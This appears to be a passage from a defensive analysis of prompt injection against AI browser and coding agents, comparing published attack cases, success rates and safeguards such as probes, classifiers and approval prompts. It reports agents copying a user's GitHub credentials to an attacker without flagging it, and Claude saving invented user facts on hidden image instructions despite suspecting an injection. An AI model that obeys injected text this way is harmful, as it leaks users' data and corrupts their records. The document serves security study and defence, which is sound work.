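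LayerX found one such flaw in 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX's malicious page contained a puzzle that rewarded deliberately wrong answers, which led agents to treat the whole session as a game. The page then sent them to the victim's GitHub repository, where they copied login credentials from a harmless test file and passed them to the attacker. All six products LayerX tested did this, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's extension, and none flagged it as a violation. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, but LayerX said Anthropic's patch had failed. Mascellino doesn't report how many attempts LayerX made.

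A model can also recognise an attack and still follow its instructions. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes a 2026 test in which Johann Rehberger asked Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse an image of a puzzle. Dark text on the image's black background led Claude to save invented facts about the user with its memory tool. Claude would have relied on these facts in later conversations.

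Rehberger ran the test ten times. In every run, Claude either noticed a possible injection or questioned whether it should store the facts, but in five runs it stored them anyway. With so few runs, the true storage rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The attack planted data rather than stealing it, but it shows that Claude can be suspicious of a request and still carry it out. Rehberger says that, in his experience, tools from MCP servers are easier to trigger than the memory tool, perhaps because Anthropic can train the model on a tool it knows in advance.

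### Classifiers and monitors

Like Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's auto mode checks incoming text with probes and the model's proposed tool calls with a classifier.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is sceptical of relying on the first kind of check. It argues that the most effective injections now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, and that a classifier often lacks the context to tell that a message is false. The detectors that missed nearly all of ContextLeak's tools had a similar problem. OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests with one user request.

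Even so, the probes seem worth having. Anthropic published test results for them in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety. An automated attacker, optimised on 40 coding scenarios, made 200 attempts at each. The probes cut its success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes, so they offer much less protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

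The classifier on tool calls has a simpler task in one respect, because it only has to judge whether a call makes sense for the user's request, not whether a message is a lie. If the user asked for a summary of a news article, opening Gmail looks wrong however persuasive the article was. The check helps less when the harmful call looks like the expected one, such as a search that contains the user's question, or when the harmful code arrives later, as in Zenity's attack.

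Anthropic points out that an attack has to get past both checks to succeed. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss different attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both checks miss the same attacks. An injection that resembles a normal part of the task could well get past both.

### Published success rates

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 also reports a test of browser agents. Professional red-teamers developed attacks for 110 web environments by trying them on the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic then ran the attacks ten times per environment against newer models in Claude Cowork, or 1,100 attempts per model. The attacks were not adapted to the newer models.

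| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no injection safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no injection safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

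Cowork always runs the probes, so users never get the configuration without safeguards. All the successful attacks were in scenarios that Anthropic considers low-severity.

Zero successes in 1,100 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.27%. The test also doesn't show how well auto mode would resist attacks designed to get past it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, and the same caution applies to this test.

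Anthropic has since released newer versions of its two main models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card, so the Opus 5 figures probably apply to it too. Fable 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the Fable 5.1 figures may not apply to it.

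Most of the successful attacks in tests of Fable 5.1 worked on a different model, Opus 4.8. When a separate classifier detects a sensitive topic in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's software passes the request to another Claude model. In the browser test, the software switched to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, and 20 of the 29 successful attacks worked on that model. Attacks succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts that switched to Opus 4.8, compared with 0.9% of those that stayed with Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the 56.87% success rate, every successful attack worked on Opus 4.8. An attacker might be able to cause the switch by putting security-related text on a page.

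Success rates also vary widely with the test. The rate against Fable 5.1 was 56.87% in the coding test but 0.07% in a test of 14 scenarios in desktop programs. The attacker in the desktop test was optimised on those scenarios and made 200 attempts at each, and 2 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, with or without probes.

OpenAI and Google have published less detail. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 (higher is better), down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. The score covers only known attacks on one type of system. Google discussed prompt injection in its Gemini 3 model card but gave no attack success rate.

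VentureBeat warns against ranking OpenAI's score against Anthropic's 31.5% success rate for attacks on an earlier browser agent, because the attacker in Anthropic's test adapted during it. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded when typed into the chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which is mainly how a browser agent is exposed. Both companies have since released newer models, so these results are a poor guide to their current products.

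A benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm, tests models from different companies against the same attacks, but it covers coding, tools and desktop programs, not browsers. It uses 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5, and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic. For most of the others, the figure was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran without their injection safeguards, while other companies' public versions may have included some, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate Claude's relative resistance.

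When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The later figure of 4.8% includes nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the two figures aren't comparable, and the increase doesn't mean that Opus 5 got worse.

### Low rates and repeated attempts

A success rate of 1% sounds safe, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

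1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are often not independent, because an attack that fails on a particular page will probably fail there again. In Anthropic's browser test, the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 fell in 10 scenarios, whereas independent attempts with the same average success rate would have succeeded in about 26. VentureBeat gives an older example, in which attacks on Opus 4.6 in desktop programs without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after eight.

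The formula therefore tends to overstate what an attacker gains by repeating one attack, but it can understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure, because the chance of success then rises with each attempt.

Independence matters less when an attacker has many targets. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If it works on 1% of the agents that read it, the attacker gets ten victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Correlation affects only how much the number varies from one mailing to the next. The attacker might get about ten victims each time, or a hundred one time in ten and none otherwise.

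### What an approval prompt can show

When OpenAI's check on web addresses prompts the user about a request, it shows the information the agent would send. This is a good model for approval prompts because the user can judge whether they mind a particular company knowing a particular fact. A customer who sees that the agent is about to send a pharmacy "migraine relief, safe at ten weeks of pregnancy" can decide whether better search results are worth sharing that information.

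The prompt is less informative for some other tool calls.

| Tool call | What a prompt can show | What the user still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a web address | The site and any readable text in the address | Data that the agent conveys by its choice of addresses |
| Calling a tool on a remote server | The tool's name and the full arguments | What the operator does with the arguments |
| Running a script | The page and the code in the call | Code that loads later, and the data it will collect |
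| Calling a page-registered tool | The site and the full arguments | The page's function, and where it sends the arguments |

Approval prompts for scripts are the hardest for users to judge. Most users can't read JavaScript, and even a programmer can't tell from the code what private data a script will send if that depends on the page's contents. The prompt could at least name the site and warn that the script will run under the user's login there.

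LayerX recommends asking the user for approval earlier, before the agent reads from a logged-in account. In its game attack, the user would have seen a request to open their GitHub repository in the middle of a puzzle, which is easy to recognise as wrong. This helps much less when the user has asked for a summary of their email, because the agent then needs access to the mailbox.

Google includes user confirmation among its "deterministic" defences, along with cleaning up web addresses and limiting which tools can follow one another. A central policy engine applies these rules, and Google can change them with a configuration update, which is quicker than retraining a detector. A fixed rule can also trigger a confirmation request when the model detects nothing suspicious, although the rule doesn't determine how the user answers.

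People may stop reading prompts if they see too many of them. OpenAI has raised this plausible worry about link warnings, but its argument doesn't show how often people approve without reading. Zenity's attack on Google Drive doesn't show this either, because even a careful reader might have approved that plan.

Approval rates alone wouldn't settle the question, because nearly all requests are legitimate. Someone who gets 20 prompts a day and meets one attack a year should approve more than 99.9% of them. Fatigue is likely at that rate, since a person could read thousands of prompts without finding a reason to refuse. A better experiment would insert an obviously wrong destination into some prompts and count how many people noticed.

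### Limiting the harm

OpenAI argues for combining these defences because it assumes that some attacks will fool the agent. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie, and the worker will sometimes believe them, so the company also limits how much the worker can give away.

In OpenAI's terms, an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an action that can do harm). Training makes the source less effective. The address check and the confirmation restrict the sink, and they can still work after the attacker has deceived the model. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, so the address check has to deal with the rest.

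Suppose that 1,000 injections reach an agent, the model resists 990 of them, and the address check stops nine of the other ten. One attack succeeds, compared with ten without the check and 100 without the training. This holds only if the check stops the same share of attacks with or without the training. That is more plausible for a fixed rule than for a second model reading the same text, because persuasive wording has no effect on a rule. But an attacker who knows the rule can work around it, as Radware did with its ready-made addresses, and the check may then stop none of the ten.

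Training and monitoring can also reduce the number of approval prompts. If the model refuses most injections and an automatic check clears most ordinary requests, the product can ask the user only about unusual destinations or sensitive data, where the user's answer is useful.
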